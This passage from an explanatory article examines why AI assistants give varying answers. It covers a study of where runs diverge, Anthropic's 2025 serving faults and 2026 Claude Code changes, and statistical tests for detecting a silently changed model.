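A simpler version of the assistant, which searched once and then answered, found the page almost as often, in 61.8% of runs. Letting the assistant plan its searches made its answers more complete, according to an automated judge, but the documents supported 82.9% of the claims in them, compared with 95.7% for the simpler version. The researchers didn't check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

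The wording of answers varied more than their meaning. Ten runs of each question gave 45 pairs of answers per question, or 33,255 pairs in total. A language model compared the answers in each pair and judged that 8,092 pairs, about 24%, were not equivalent. For each of these pairs, Gupta and colleagues looked for the first step at which the two runs differed.

| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
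|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Number, type or content of searches | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 990 | 12.2% |
| Writing the final answer | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

The most common single difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For example, when asked about administrative and usage reporting in one product, the assistant ran four searches at once in one run and three in another.

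Gupta and colleagues' data show that about four in five of the differing pairs had already diverged before the assistant began its final answer. This is slightly weaker than their conclusion that most divergence begins in planning what to retrieve. Searches account for 43.9% of the pairs, or 53.5% when pairs that differed in the final writing are excluded. The search category also includes 823 pairs with small differences in phrasing and no single step where the runs clearly diverged. Excluding those as well lowers the share to 47%.

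Even that doesn't establish that the earlier difference caused the later one. The researchers traced only pairs whose answers differed in meaning, and they don't report how often the searches differed in the other 76% of pairs. If searches differ in nearly every pair of runs, a search will usually be the first difference, even in pairs where it had no effect on the answer. Gupta and colleagues propose fixing the number of searches and running the questions again, which would test the causal link.

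The boundaries between the categories are also somewhat arbitrary. Two searches counted as different in content if their score for shared words was below 0.40, and the researchers didn't try other cut-offs. The percentages describe one assistant and one kind of question. Some of the variation may come from rounding on the servers, which the experiment didn't separate from sampling.

The pairs that differed only in the final writing include some of the worst cases for users. In 185 of them, the two answers contradicted each other on a fact. In one pair, one answer said that a production sandbox, a separate working area in the software, "cannot be reset", and the other said that it could be, with caution. Those two sentences share most of their words, so an automated text comparison could easily rate them as similar.

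### Changes that resemble luck or learning

Gupta and colleagues held their system fixed while they measured it, but a commercial provider may change its system at any time. A user who notices a different answer may think it is due to chance or that the model has learned something. Each of the usual changes to a system leaves somewhat different evidence.

| Change | Are the weights the same? | How it differs from a lucky draw |
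|---|---|---|
| The provider points a model name at new weights | No | Answers to many kinds of prompt shift on one date and stay shifted |
| The provider lowers the numerical precision | A rounded copy | Answers shift in the same lasting way, often by less |
| The service routes requests between models | Not for every request | Answers to one prompt may fall into distinct groups |
| The provider edits the system prompt | Yes | Habits change across topics, but only in products that use that prompt |
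| The service adds text from memory | Yes | The change follows the account and stops when memory is off |
| A tool returns live data | Yes | Facts in the answer change when the source does |

Temperature zero offers no protection against most of these, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented an early case of the first kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found the later one much worse at telling prime numbers from composites. Someone who used "GPT-4" throughout that spring could have seen the change without being told that the weights were different.

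Lower precision saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so a weight of 0.637 might become 0.6. The provider does this rounding once, and every later request uses the same rounded weights. Unlike the rounding that varies with the batch, it therefore changes the distribution of answers without adding variation between requests.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

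Faults in the serving software can also change answers while the weights stay fixed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September that year.

The earliest problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers made this much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misdirected.

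The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message. Some users got several poor answers in a row while others saw nothing unusual. To the affected users, it must have looked as if the model had changed, and comparing their experiences with other users' would have confused them.

From 25 August, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's TPU servers caused them to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The company reversed the change on 2 September.

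The last fault surfaced when engineers fixed an older one. In December 2024, they noticed that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. This happened because part of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and part used 32-bit numbers, so the two parts could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. Greedy decoding does not prevent this error, because the token it should choose may be missing.

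Anthropic's tests missed all this for weeks. The company writes that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the damage doesn't show in a test score. A rare fault also has little effect on a score. If 0.8% of requests go wrong, a test with 500 single questions contains about four affected answers. Even if all four change from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.8 points, which is less than the ordinary spread between identical runs of the coding benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used.

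Anthropic also says that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Users have no way to check this.

### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic published another account in April 2026, after about two months of complaints about Claude Code. Three separate changes had caused the problems, and two were deliberate.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, from "high" to "medium". The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* attributes the change to extreme delays for some users and reports that internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users disagreed, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

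The second change was meant to save time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning from the context once, but from 26 March to 10 April a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic as saying that this "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive". The model was working from a context with pieces missing, which a user could easily have mistaken for a weaker model.

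On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction for shorter replies to the system prompt. Combined with other prompt edits, the instruction made the model's code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

All three faults were in the software around the model. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. Anyone with access to both the product and the interface can compare their answers. If answers get worse only in the product, the weights are probably not the cause.

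Internal tests had again missed the problem. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public, the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt change. Stella Laurenzo had published an independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower.

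With so many sessions, chance is unlikely to explain a clear shift. But a change in the kind of work done in those sessions could also produce one, and the session files alone aren't enough to identify which of the company's changes was responsible. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but a lower default effort and disappearing reasoning would fit much of it.

### Telling a changed model from a lucky draw

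Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 60% of the time, and the provider replaces it with one that answers "yes" 50% of the time. An answer from before the change and one from after would differ 50% of the time, but two answers from the original model would already differ 48% of the time. The user therefore needs to compare many answers from before and after to detect the change.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a formal test of whether a service's answers follow the same distribution as those from a trusted copy of the model. An auditor collects answers from both, using the same prompts and decoding settings, and compares them. According to *DiFR* (2025), the method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on a service that reveals nothing else.

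The test uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It starts from a similarity score k for any two answers, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character or token. If x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and y and y′ are two from the service, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. When the two sources have the same distribution, an answer from one resembles an answer from the other as much as it resembles its own kind, and the result is zero.

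In the yes-or-no example, k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the original model match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two answers from the replacement match with probability 0.50. The probability is also 0.50 for one answer from each model. MMD² is therefore 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

A finite sample will rarely give an MMD² of exactly zero, even if nothing has changed, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set this by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups, calculating MMD² between the groups, and repeating this thousands of times. The auditor reports a change only if the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, which fixes the rate of false alarms at about 5%. The rate of missed changes depends on the number of answers, and for the 60% and 50% models it is roughly as follows.

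| Answers from each source | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 70% |
| 200 | 5% | 48% |
| 400 | 5% | 19% |
| 800 | 5% | 2% |

These error rates are for a one-word answer to a single prompt. Longer answers to many prompts carry more information, so an auditor often needs fewer of them. But comparing texts position by position can make two nearly identical answers look unrelated, because one extra word near the beginning shifts everything after it.

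Another method, which *DiFR* calls the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It ranks the service's answer among the copy's answers by the probabilities the copy assigns to them. If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its answers should fall evenly across the ranks. If it samples at a lower temperature, for example, its answers will bunch towards the more probable end. The test requires the copy's probabilities as well as its text.

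Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of a closed model, but users can save their own answers and compare them with later ones. Someone who runs the test every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so regular checks need a stricter threshold. Because of sticky routing, 400 answers collected in one afternoon may all come from the same faulty server. Spreading the requests over different days and sessions makes the answers more representative.

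Tests that compare the whole distribution of answers need very large samples to detect rare faults. If a fault lowered the share of correct answers from 60% to 59.2%, detecting it four times out of five would take about 59,000 answers from the service with the fault and another 59,000 from the service without it. Checking for a specific symptom can work far better when the symptom is distinctive. Thai characters almost never belong in an English answer about code, so even one is a good reason to investigate. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

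### From a measured change to its cause

A positive result from any of these tests doesn't identify the cause. Someone outside the provider can rule out some possibilities by turning memory off or by calling the model directly instead of through the product, but can't see which server handled a request or what text the provider added to it.

Gupta and colleagues had a record of each step, so they could locate the first difference between two runs. Rinberg and colleagues had only the replies from OpenAI's servers. They could count the points where the replies diverged, but changing batches, an imperfectly applied seed or servers with different hardware could each have produced the same pattern.

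Even a provider's records may not be enough to explain why answers changed. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers can read users' conversations, which made it harder for them to find examples of the 2025 faults. The fault in the token-selection method appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5. They also suspected it in Sonnet 4 and removed the code from that model, although they never reproduced the fault there.
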